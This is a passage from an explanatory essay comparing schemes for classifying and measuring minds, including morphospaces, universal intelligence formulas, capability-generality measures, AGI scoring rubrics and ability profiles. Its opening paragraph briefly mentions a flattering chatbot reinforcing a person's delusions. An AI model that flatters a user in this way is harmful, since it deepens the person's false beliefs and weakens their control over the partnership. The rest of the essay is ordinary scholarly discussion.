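The third space covers pairs of people and AI systems. Solé and colleagues describe instrumental pairs, such as a person and a robot vacuum cleaner, in which the person makes the decisions. In co-operative pairs, such as a scientist and a language model, both contribute substantially. In integrated pairs, the two are linked so closely that they share perception and decisions, as they might through a brain implant. An integrated pair can go wrong if the person loses control, for example by becoming so attached to a flattering chatbot that it reinforces their delusions.

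In the text, the axes of this space are the AI's complexity, the depth of exchange between the two sides, and how much control the person has. The diagram's caption replaces the person's control with the complexity of the person's thinking. Solé and colleagues say that even a very capable person can lose control in this way, so a healthy partnership and a harmful one could occupy the same point on the caption's axes.

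### What an empty region means

Shanahan's chart has two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. A brick is low on both. Bees, octopuses and cats are less like us than other people are, but they have bodies and needs as we do, and they share ancestors with us. Shanahan puts language models at the far edge of the occupied area, because they are very human-like in their use of language and stranger than an octopus in almost every other way. He calls the region beyond them the "void of inscrutability". Anything there would be conscious but nothing like a human.

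Shanahan leaves that void empty because, following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that words such as "conscious" get their meaning from our dealings with beings whose behaviour we can make sense of. If we could never make sense of something, however complex, the word wouldn't apply to it. Someone who thinks consciousness is a hidden fact would say that the region might be full but we couldn't tell. Shanahan doesn't expect the chart to settle this. He calls its purpose "purely rhetorical", and in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) he describes plotting such a chart as foolish.

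Solé and colleagues want to learn from the empty parts of their spaces, and suggest several explanations for them. Some kinds of mind may be physically impossible or unstable. Others may be possible but out of evolution's reach, since evolution can only modify what already exists and tends to keep whatever uses little energy. Researchers may also have missed some minds because they mostly study and build things that resemble familiar ones. For minds without neurons, Solé and colleagues say the gaps aren't signs of impossibility, but they later describe the gaps in all three spaces as reflecting deep constraints and trade-offs. Both could be true of different gaps, but the diagrams can't show which explanation applies to which gap.

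Some boxes will inevitably be empty. Dividing each of three axes into ten levels gives 1,000 boxes, so a diagram of 40 systems leaves at least 960 of them empty. If values on two of the axes tend to rise together, as spatial and developmental complexity probably do, especially few systems will fall in the boxes that combine a high value of one with a low value of the other.

The width of a gap also means little when positions are only relative. If we know that a bee has more agency than a robot, but not how much more, we can draw them a millimetre apart or at opposite ends of the page, and both diagrams will be correct. Raup's shells don't have this problem, because anyone can measure a shell and check its position. He could also draw the missing shells, so biologists could ask what would be wrong with them, for example whether a loosely coiled one would break too easily. But nobody can work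 out what a mind would be like from its agency and computational complexity. There are numerical measures of what minds can do, but they don't give coordinates for how minds are built.

The choice of axes is also a matter of judgement. Ricard Solé worked on both the 2017 and 2026 spaces, yet their axes differ. Human-likeness is an especially awkward axis because a language model can resemble us in one respect and differ greatly in others. In a talk synopsis published by AISB (2026), Ball argues against using the human mind as the standard at all.

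The surest way to find out whether an empty region is impossible is to build a system that belongs there. Solé and colleagues think hybrids of living tissue and machinery are the best candidates, and engineers have already connected cultured neurons to robots so that the neurons guide the robots' movements. The space of human-AI pairs has changed even faster. The region where a person can have a long, complicated conversation with a machine was almost empty for decades, until language models filled it.

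## Classifying minds by what they can do

A slime mould and a hiker with a map are built very differently, but both can find the shortest way through a maze, so classifying minds by what they can do puts them together, at least for mazes. To compare them more widely, we have to combine their results on many tasks and decide how much each task counts. Some researchers give simple tasks more weight, others sort tasks by difficulty, and many recent schemes for AI have a separate score for each ability.

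### One score for every environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the idea of achieving goals in a wide range of environments into a formula. An agent, which can be a person, an animal or a program, receives an observation and a reward from its environment, chooses an action, and repeats this indefinitely. In a chess environment, for example, the observation could be the position on the board and the reward could come with a win. The score of an agent π is

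Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity in bits, so each extra bit halves its weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of less than one in a million.

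Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. For example, the simplest continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, but the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. An agent that expected 58 would be right in some environments, but those environments have little weight.

Success in one environment can also be luck. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. You get the note if you say yes and lose it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any sensible person would say yes, but this time the man shoots anyone who does. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive. Averaging over many environments makes such luck matter less.

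Deep Blue scores very low on this measure because it can only play chess, a single, fairly complicated environment. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher. It would score higher still if it could plan. Suppose an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for resting, nothing for climbing, and sixteen times the resting reward for sliding down. A program that considers only its next reward will stay at the bottom. AIXI, a theoretical agent that takes every computable environment into account, has the highest possible score, but no computer could run it exactly.

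Legg and Hutter don't know how well a person would score, but they suggest that people might not do very well compared with some learning programs, because much of the brain specialises in signals from the human senses. People made slow progress in Dubey and colleagues' game without visual clues, which gives some support to this, but the formula covers rewards over an unlimited time rather than in a single game.

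### Simple for which computer?

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents could depend on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used to define complexity. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. But Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the effect can be arbitrarily large.

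Their method is to choose a reference machine that favors a particular environment. Suppose an environment behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, but never gives reward again once the agent acts. We can design a reference machine on which this environment has an extremely short program, and therefore nearly all the weight, so that doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy possible. With a similar environment that punishes AIXI's first move, AIXI can score close to 0 while other agents score close to 1.

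The fixed limit on how much switching machines can change complexity gives little protection, because reducing an environment's complexity by only 10 bits multiplies its weight by 1,024. Leike and Hutter consider their rigged machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. We could require a short translation between the chosen machine and some standard machine, but then we would have to choose the standard.

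Nobody would pick a machine like these by accident, so the theorem doesn't show that every version of the measure is useless. But ordinary choices of machine matter too. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a practical test that generates random programs in a language with eight basic symbols, discards any that run for too long, and uses the rest as environments. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments count for more. Legg and Veness point out that a language designed for handling lists would produce more environments involving lists, and one designed for logic would produce more logical puzzles. A machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in would produce more realistic tasks. That would make the score more useful, but only because somebody had chosen a task distribution that suited our world.

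Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off must depend on the machine, but some imbalance is unavoidable. There are infinitely many environments and their weights add up to at most 1, so a finite number of them always carry 99.9 per cent of the total weight. If an environment that includes surgery takes a million bits to describe, success in it adds at most 2^(−1,000,000) to the score. Good results in simple environments might still indicate that an agent could learn surgery, but they don't guarantee it. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) notes that a very intelligent agent might do worse than a less intelligent one on some problems, and that a problem's weight in the formula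 doesn't measure its difficulty. For example, an extremely complicated environment is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does.

Alexander proposes replacing the weights with an election, in which each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more reward there. A single environment isn't enough to compare two agents, because one could earn the same reward by blindly repeating the other's moves. If there were only finitely many voters, a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow would imply that any method meeting certain reasonable conditions lets one voter decide every result. With infinitely many voters, other methods exist, but mathematicians have proved that nobody can give an explicit example of one. These methods can also disagree about which agent wins, so we still have to choose among them.

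### Capability and generality

A single score can't distinguish someone who solves all the easy tasks from someone who solves a scattering of easy and hard ones. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues therefore use two measures. They arrange tasks by difficulty, *h*, and work out the share of tasks that an agent solves at each level, ψ(*h*). Capability is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*.

They also calculate the curve's first moment, which is larger when more of the agent's successes are on hard tasks:

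*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*.

The spread is *S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²), and generality is 1/*S*. Here are three imaginary agents on tasks with difficulties from 0 to 10:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Ψ | *M* | *S* | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | All up to 5, none beyond | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Unlimited |
| Ben | Half at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Cleo | None up to 5, all beyond | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

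All three have the same capability. For Ana, 2*M* and Ψ² are both 25, so her spread is zero. For Ben, 2*M* is 50, so his spread is √(50 − 25), or 5. Generality also has a normalised version, which runs from −1 to 1. Ana scores 1 on it, Ben 0 and Cleo −1.

Ben might be a specialist who can solve every word problem but no number problems. His generality score would then be low, even if nobody had thought of sorting the tasks into words and numbers. But it would be equally low if he were erratic, with a 50 per cent chance of solving any task, so the score alone can't show which he is.

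If two agents both have unlimited generality, the more capable one can solve everything the other can, so no choice of weights could reverse their ranking. However, an agent can have unlimited generality without being able to do much, as would a household robot that could do every trivial chore and nothing harder. The measure also covers only the tasks in the test, so we can't infer anything about an agent's musical ability from its unlimited generality on mazes.

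### Mazes, letters and distorted pictures

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues gave 23 mazes to 496 people, who had to choose a route that collected as many dots as possible. A maze's difficulty depended on features such as its size and the number of steps. Normalised generality averaged 0.31, and about 13 per cent of people had negative scores, which means they tended to do worse on easier mazes than on harder ones. Generality was almost unrelated to capability, with a correlation of 0.03. This kind of generality is different from g, because some people were very general even though no single factor accounted for more than 12.3 per cent of the variation in scores.

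In another test, 48 people and 12 programs had to continue or complete series of letters. The difficulty scale was a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that also accounts for running time. People's normalised generality averaged 0.45, and more capable people tended to be more general. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet, as in A, C, E, G, were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult series of this kind but missed easy series that followed other patterns.

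The researchers also reanalysed an experiment on 1,472 people, five macaques and six image-recognition networks. Each saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it showed. People had the highest capability and generality. On the least distorted pictures, people and monkeys always averaged above 60 per cent, which none of the networks did. Capability and generality had a correlation of 0.92, but this may be due to the narrow range of difficulties and the use of group averages. The networks are also too old for us to learn much about current systems from them.

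People aren't always more general than computer programs. On a test that required learning from rewards, simple learning programs were about as capable as people but more general.

All these results depend on the difficulty scale. If the features used to rate the mazes don't capture what people find hard, people's successes will be scattered along the scale and their generality will look low, even if a better scale would show them to be consistent. So the averages of 0.31 and 0.45 don't show that people are more specialised at mazes than at letter series. The picture test has the same problem, because a distortion that makes a picture only slightly harder for a person might make it far harder for a network.

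Hernández-Orallo and colleagues used 419 programs that sorted iris flowers into three species to show how much results can depend on the scale of difficulty. One scale rated a flower as difficult if the flowers most like it belonged to other species, and the other if it took many questions to identify. On the first scale, a neural network was the most capable program, and more capable programs tended to be less general (a correlation of −0.32). On the second, a much simpler statistical method was the most capable, and the correlation between capability and generality was 0.11.

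Changing the difficulty scale can alter the results even if the tasks stay in the same order. Suppose we replace each difficulty *h* with *h*²/10, so that the scale still runs from 0 to 10. Ana now solves everything up to 2.5, so her capability is 2.5. Ben still solves half the tasks at every level, so his capability is still 5. Ana is now half as capable as Ben, though her generality is still unlimited.

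Tasks may not even have the same order of difficulty for very different minds. Catching a moth in the dark is easy for a bat and impossible for an unaided person. If we rated each task by how many people failed it, people would look general almost automatically. The letter series avoid this problem because their difficulty is defined using the theory of computation, yet it still predicts fairly well what people find hard. Nobody has a comparable scale for cooking a meal or comforting a friend.

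### Chollet's measure of efficiency

The two-part measure can apply to skill or to learning, but these experiments tested only what agents could already do. Legg and Hutter's measure counts learning within each environment, but an agent can also score well with knowledge somebody gave it. Leike and Hutter point out that an agent could get as close as we like to AIXI's score by memorising enough of AIXI's first actions. Chollet would call such an agent skilled but not intelligent.

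His formula gives credit for skill that the learner had to work out from limited information. In simplified form, each task contributes

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The learner's intelligence is the average of these contributions over a chosen range of tasks. The full formula also allows for different courses of training, each weighted by its probability.

Chollet defines the last three terms using the shortest program that solves the task well enough. Priors are the share of that program the learner effectively has before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives at each step of training, as a fraction of the program's length. If a quick learner gets everything it needs from ten lessons, another ninety that repeat them add nothing to its experience, while a slow learner may need all hundred, so all of them count.

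Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing if we start with the learner's priors and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. For example, suppose a learner sees −0.75 labelled "no" and 0.15 labelled "yes". The simplest rule might be that positive numbers are labelled "yes". That rule fails if the next number, −0.1, is also a "yes", but a learner that remembered both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would get it right.

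Suppose two learners reach the same skill on a task whose shortest solution is 1,000 bits long, and value × skill is 1 for both. One learner starts with 200 of those bits and gets 300 bits of relevant experience. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.5, so it scores 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3), or 1. The other starts with 800 bits because its engineers built in most of the answer, and it gets 100 bits of experience. Its generalisation difficulty is 0.1, so it scores 0.1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.11.

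Nobody can calculate these numbers for a real mind. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, and nobody knows the shortest program for nursing or how much of it a newborn's brain contains. We would also need to know the probability of every possible course of training. Chollet offers the formula as a guide and hopes researchers will find computable approximations.

The formula also requires someone to choose the tasks and decide how much each counts. Chollet chooses human tasks, and thinks we can compare two minds fairly only on tasks that both can learn to the same standard. We could use his measure to compare two children learning chess, but not to compare a person with a bird called a nutcracker at finding thousands of buried seeds, if no person can match the bird.

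Legg and Hutter reject the related idea that intelligence should depend on how much computing power a mind uses. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. One could similarly object that being born with more useful knowledge shouldn't make a mind less intelligent. This objection is reasonable if we want to know what a mind can do, but weaker if we want to know how well it would cope with something that neither evolution nor its engineers had prepared it for.

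### Levels of AGI

In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a simpler scheme for AI, a grid with one column for narrow systems and another for general ones. The rows rank performance. The lowest is for systems with no AI, and the next, "emerging", is for those at least as good as an unskilled person. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the relevant skill, and "superhuman" systems are better than everyone. In this scheme, Deep Blue is a narrow virtuoso and ChatGPT, as it was in 2023, is an emerging general system.

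Like the measures of capability and generality, the grid separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. But it has only two values for generality, so it can't show that one general system is broader than another. A general system has to reach its performance level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid doesn't specify these tasks, so whether a system counts as general depends on which ones are chosen.

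### Ten abilities and a total

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does specify what to test. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores ten abilities, each worth up to 10 points. The abilities come from the psychologists' hierarchy that Carroll helped to develop.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
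|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores are more informative than the totals. The scale measures ability only up to the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025, so later models can't score higher by being better at it.

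Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to adding up the points with equal weights. A system with 90 per cent for speed gets 9 points towards AGI even if it can't remember anything new from one session to the next. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. If we multiplied GPT-5's ten scores and took the tenth root instead, its total would be 0, because it scored 0 for storing memories. That seems too harsh, since a person with severe amnesia would also get almost nothing.

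The choice of abilities matters as much as how they are combined. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities from a standard list of sixteen. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to sensing and moving, so a system with perfect scores for thinking and zero for sensing and moving would get 0.5 out of 1 for generality.

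*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the ten-ability definition requires breadth across subjects but not success in new conditions. A system could therefore score highly by preparing separately for each ability, and might still be poor at learning something not on the list. The definition also leaves out the ability to act independently.

### Profiles without a total

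We can also leave the scores separate. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) uses 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover things that make a question harder without requiring a different ability, such as its length. Each question is rated on every scale for how much it demands, and each AI system gets a profile of the levels it can handle.

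In one well-known test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting where Sally will look for the marble might demand level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in arithmetic. If a system's levels on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, we can predict that the system will fail because its level on the second scale is too low. We couldn't predict this from an average score. The model DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8 per cent on a mathematics test, for example, but we can't tell from that figure which questions it would get wrong.

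Zhou and colleagues used a language model to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and then profiled 15 language models. Larger models had more knowledge, while models that reasoned step by step before answering did better at logic, mathematics and, more surprisingly, social understanding. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than rival methods did, especially for new kinds of task, which is good evidence that the scales measure something useful about language models. The scales leave out abilities these models don't use, such as hearing, and a profile describes current ability rather than how much a system could learn with practice.

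Google DeepMind's newer scheme includes learning. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) list ten faculties: perception, producing speech or actions, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, knowledge of one's own thinking, control of one's own behaviour, problem solving and social understanding. They propose giving the same unpublished tests to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system's profile would then show what percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty.

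They acknowledge that good tests don't yet exist for several of the faculties, including learning. They also leave out speed and a system's tendencies, such as how readily it takes risks, and suggest measuring these separately. Tools also make it harder to compare systems with people, because a system that can search the internet may do well on a memory test without remembering anything. For a fair comparison, people would at least need the same tools.

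Human-level performance is also a higher standard in this scheme than it sounds. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on even one of the ten faculties has significant weaknesses. If people's scores on each faculty followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, only one person in eleven would be above the median on all ten, and the other ten people would have significant weaknesses by this standard. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would pass.

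The scheme does not yet cover abilities that people lack, so it would not count a bat's ability to echolocate better than any person. Burnell and colleagues mention that some machines can already sense their surroundings with laser pulses, and they hope to include such abilities in later versions.

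## How the classifications compare and what a good one needs

Most of these schemes cover only some kinds of mind. DeepMind's tests, for example, are for people and AI systems, and Solé and colleagues needed three separate spaces. To see how far the schemes agree, we can classify the same seven minds under four of them. The seven are a person alone, a person with a notebook and a computer, a chimpanzee, an ant colony, a slime mould, the chess program Deep Blue, and a 2026 language-model agent (a model such as Fable or Astra that can use software tools to carry out tasks).

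### Seven minds under four schemes

For the morphospace, the table uses two of the axes that Solé and colleagues used to compare brains and artificial agents. Capability and generality describe how each mind would do on an imagined test with tasks of every difficulty in navigation, arithmetic, reading, board games and handling objects. An asterisk marks a judgement that goes beyond the published scheme. The last two columns are all judgements, because nobody has given all seven minds the same tests.

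| Mind | Dennett's creatures | Agency; computational complexity | Capability; generality* | Strongest and weakest abilities* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Gregorian | High; high* | Medium; high | Learning from others; mental arithmetic |
| Person with notebook and computer | Gregorian | High*; very high* | High; medium | Calculation; quick reactions |
| Chimpanzee | Popperian, perhaps Gregorian* | High*; medium* | Low; medium | Keeping track of food; language |
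| Ant colony | Skinnerian* | Low; low* | Very low; low | Moving loads together; arithmetic |
| Slime mould | Darwinian* | Low*; low* | Very low; unclear | Finding short routes; almost everything else |
| Deep Blue | Popperian, in chess only* | Low; high | Low; very low | Chess; everything else |
| Language-model agent | Gregorian* | Low; high | High; medium | Mathematics; handling objects |

Some of the judgements are shaky. The ant colony counts as Skinnerian because single ants can learn which smell leads to food, and the colony strengthens trails that lead to food. The slime mould hardly fits Dennett's tower. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour reported that slime moulds learned to ignore bitter but harmless substances. A purely Darwinian creature couldn't do this, but learning to ignore something is also different from learning from rewards, as Skinnerian creatures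 do.

Every scheme puts the slime mould at or near the bottom and the person with a computer at or near the top. The positions of the minds in between vary a lot from scheme to scheme. Deep Blue and the language-model agent have the same position in the morphospace, although Deep Blue can only play chess and the agent can write a legal brief or prove a theorem. The agent and the person are both Gregorian, since both use words and tools that others made, but they are at opposite ends of the agency axis.

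The person with a computer shows that even when two measures come from the same scheme, one can rise while the other falls. Suppose that Ana, who could solve every task up to difficulty 5 and none beyond, gets a computer that lets her solve half of the tasks from 5 to 10, the ones that are mostly calculation. Her capability rises from 5 to 7.5. But the spread of her successes rises from 0 to √(62.5 − 56.25), or 2.5, so her generality falls from unlimited to 0.4. By this measure she is less general, even though she can do everything she could do before and much more, so the measure doesn't match what most people mean by "general".

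Ability profiles can also conflict with this measure. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets a fair score on every task, while the second fails two of them completely, so the first looks broader on a profile of the six scores. But the second is more general by their measure, because it fails mainly at hard questions, while the first misses every question in one subject, however easy.

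A classification also has to specify what counts as one mind. *Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans* describes a rare experiment in which people and ants attempted the same puzzle, moving a large load through narrow gaps. People did better on average because they understood the puzzle well enough to rule out many moves. But ants became more efficient in larger groups, while people became less efficient. The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that up to 26 people worked together, and that in some trials, where their communication was restricted to roughly what ants have, groups fell back on the most obvious moves. No single ant could grasp the whole puzzle, so the table's entry for a colony would not apply to an individual ant, and its entry for a person might not apply to a group of people.

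### Kinds of mind

These schemes can disagree without any of them being mistaken, just as one library can shelve books by subject and another by author. Some groupings are still more useful than others. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of things that are both round and green, such as Granny Smith apples and some tennis balls. They have nothing else in common, so we learn nothing more about an object by putting it in this group. But if we learn that an animal is a chimpanzee, we can predict its diet, lifespan and much of its anatomy. Philosophers call groups like chimpanzees natural kinds.

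The philosopher Richard Boyd argued that a natural kind is a group whose members have a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. No single property has to be shared by every member. A chimpanzee that has lost its hair is still a chimpanzee, since it has most of the other properties and the same biology produced them.

Buckner, in *A Property Cluster Theory of Cognition*, applies this idea to minds. He identifies eight kinds of flexibility that psychologists look for when they test whether an animal is thinking or merely reacting. An animal can lack some of them and still count as thinking, but the eight must tend to occur together, and at least one shared mechanism must explain why. Buckner therefore considers how a mind does something as well as what it does. A slime mould can solve a maze, as a hiker can, but it relies on the physics of flow, so we can't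 expect it to share the hiker's other abilities.

Minds with no common ancestor could still belong to the same kind if they worked in the same way. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain neurons in monkeys respond to the difference between the reward the animal expected and the reward it got. Some computer programs learn from almost the same signal. Their inventors had studied theories of animal learning, which partly explains the resemblance, but it still shows that a brain and a machine can share a mechanism. How much they share depends on how abstractly we describe them. They have nothing in common if we describe their cells and chips, but a description as broad as "responds to its surroundings" would also fit a thermostat.

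By this standard, "general intelligence" is a better category for people than for minds in general, because one ability predicts others better in a person than in a machine. Dennett's floors have the same problem. A person who can discuss a recipe can also pick up a spoon, but the language-model agent may only be able to discuss the recipe, so calling it Gregorian supports fewer predictions than calling a person Gregorian.

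### Descent or likeness

Biologists had a similar argument over how to classify living things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phylogenetic Inference* describes how, from the late 1950s, one group wanted to sort organisms by overall similarity because they doubted that anyone could know enough about ancestry. Their opponents, the cladists, wanted every group to consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. Crocodiles look more like lizards than birds but are more closely related to birds. The biologist Ernst Mayr wanted to keep crocodiles with the reptiles and give birds a group of their own, because birds have so many distinctive adaptations. The cladists largely won, and biologists now usually count birds as dinosaurs.

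Grouping by descent is especially useful for animals because relatives are likely to share inherited mechanisms, even ones nobody has looked for. That is a good reason to expect a chimpanzee's brain to work much like ours. Similar traits may be a poor guide to how two animals differ in other ways, because they can evolve separately, as wings did in birds and bats.

But a single family tree can't hold all seven minds. It would include the person, the chimpanzee, the ants and the slime mould, but not Deep Blue or the language-model agent. It would also have no place for the person with a computer, because the computer has no biological ancestors. Classifying by descent would put us closer to the slime mould than to a machine we can talk to. That is correct for ancestry, but of little use to someone who wants to know which of the two could help with a particular task.

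AI models have family trees, because developers often make a new model by modifying an old one. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them. One model from IBM had 146 descendants over five generations. The models' descriptions, which cover things like licences and languages, were more similar within a family than between models chosen at random. But two models adapted from the same parent had, on average, descriptions more like each other's than like the parent's, because developers tend to make the same changes, such as dropping every language except English. Ancestry is therefore a weaker guide to a model's traits than to an animal's. The descriptions also contain little information about how well a model reasons. *PhyloLM* (2024) instead compares the text that models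 produce, and recovers known families from it, so descent does affect what models do.

We can compare minds that have no common ancestor only by their likeness or their shared mechanisms. Both methods require someone to judge which similarities count, which the cladists hoped to avoid. Ancestry is also harder to define for minds than for bodies. For example, a language model has no human parents, but it has learned from many of the same books as a well-read person.

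### When one mind ranks above another

We can sometimes rank two minds without deciding which tasks matter most. If one does at least as well as the other on every task, and better on at least one, it ranks higher whatever the weights. Mathematicians call this a partial order, because it ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. Suppose we test four of our minds on two tasks, with these invented scores:

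| Mind | Playing chess | Making coffee in a strange kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Person with computer | 1 | 0.9 |
| Person alone | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Deep Blue | 1 | 0 |
| Chimpanzee | 0 | 0.2 |

The person with a computer ranks above the other three, and the person alone ranks above the chimpanzee. But Deep Blue is better than the person alone at chess and worse at making coffee, so we can't rank those two without weighting the tasks. The same is true of Deep Blue and the chimpanzee. If chess has a weight of *w* and coffee has the rest, the person alone averages 0.9 − 0.5*w* and Deep Blue averages *w*, so Deep Blue ranks higher only if chess has more than 60 per cent of the weight.

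Adding tasks makes it harder to rank one mind above another. Once each of two minds has beaten the other at something, no further task can put one above the other. If scores on different tasks were unrelated, two minds would have an even chance of being rankable on two tasks, but only one chance in 512 on ten. People's scores on different tasks are correlated, which makes ranking easier. But even if the scores on all ten tasks correlated at 0.5 and followed a bell curve, one of two randomly chosen people would be ahead on all ten only about 18 per cent of the time. Programs are also hard to rank. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues mention a competition for programs that play many video games, in which different programs were best at different games.

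The safest rankings are those in which one mind includes the other. A person with a computer can do at least as well as they could without it on any task that doesn't forbid the computer, because they can always switch it off. People don't include nutcrackers or bats in this way, so no human ranks above either on every task. Calling humans more general than bats therefore requires weighting the tasks, and even a simple count gives each task the same weight. The choice of weights may be reasonable, but it needs a defence.

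### The human yardstick

Somebody therefore has to choose the tasks, and Chollet thinks they should be human ones. He writes that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary", because human tasks are the only ones we can yet assess meaningfully. He doubts that we would recognise intelligence in a system whose tasks didn't overlap with ours. He points out that people are slow to see intelligence in an octopus's camouflage, though it is complicated and highly adaptable. They also don't call markets or biological evolution intelligent, even though both fit common definitions.

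Like Legg and Hutter, researchers in universal psychometrics want a scale that doesn't depend on humans. They try to measure the abilities of people, animals, machines and groups of any of these. *AI Evaluation (2014)* describes its ideal as a test for "any biological or artificial system that exists at this time or in the future". Such a test would have to adjust itself to each test-taker.

Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, proposes to rate a task's difficulty by how much computation it takes to find and check a method that works well enough, so the rating doesn't depend on how many people fail. In one example task, a dolphin saw two boards with different numbers of dots and got a reward for choosing the one with fewer. Researchers have given similar tasks to salamanders, angelfish, hyenas and elephants. Human adults find the task easy if they are allowed to count,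 and a fairly simple program could do it perfectly.

This might free the measurement of difficulty from human performance, but it doesn't tell us which tasks to include. Hernández-Orallo also warns that averaging scores on different tasks may make no sense, since a point on one may not be worth a point on another. Not every mind can take the same test, either. *On the universality of cognitive tests (2013)* notes that psychologists often measure one ability with different tests for different kinds of subject. *Machine Psychometrics (2026)* argues that researchers should adapt human tests for machines, not simply reuse them. But if the tests differ, we need some other reason to believe they measure the same thing.

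Chollet is right that we can't score intelligence without choosing tasks. Legg and Hutter also choose tasks, though less obviously, when they choose a reference machine. But the tasks don't have to be human ones. Psychologists got clear results when they tested nutcrackers' memory for locations with experiments built around what the birds do. Human tasks suit engineers who want to build a machine with human abilities, but they are a poor test of whether human intelligence is general-purpose, because almost any mind would look general if we tested it only on tasks it could do.

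### An atlas of intelligence

In *Mapping Intelligence*, Bhatnagar, Alexandrova and colleagues propose a way to compare minds without putting humans at the centre. They object to the common practice in AI of plotting results as a percentage of human performance, which always puts humans at 100 per cent. They call this a "Ptolemaic" model, after the astronomer who put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They want to build an atlas, a shared collection of many maps, with humans in different places depending on what each map measures.

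The atlas would need a list of minds, a catalogue of tests and a store of results. It would cover single animals and swarms, people with and without technology, extinct species, old computer programs and imaginary minds. Its groupings would have to be based mainly on behaviour, because machines have no genes to compare. Bhatnagar and colleagues also want the maps to start from observations, with any assumptions stated, so that people with different theories can use the same data.

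Existing maps fall short of this because none has both wide coverage and good data. The 2016 version of Shanahan's chart includes a brick, several animals, the Go program AlphaGo and humans, but he placed them all by intuition. A chart of Herrmann's results for children, chimpanzees and orangutans uses real scores, but only for three species of ape. In 2007 Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner surveyed people about beings as different as robots and the dead, but their data show how much of a mind people think these beings have, not what the beings can do.

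The atlas would let users choose and combine the dimensions, so two people could draw different maps from the same results. We should expect this, because most pairs of minds can't be ranked without weighting the dimensions. A greater difficulty is that few tests work for more than one kind of mind. The puzzle given to ants and people does, but it needed a load on wheels and a version large enough for 26 people.
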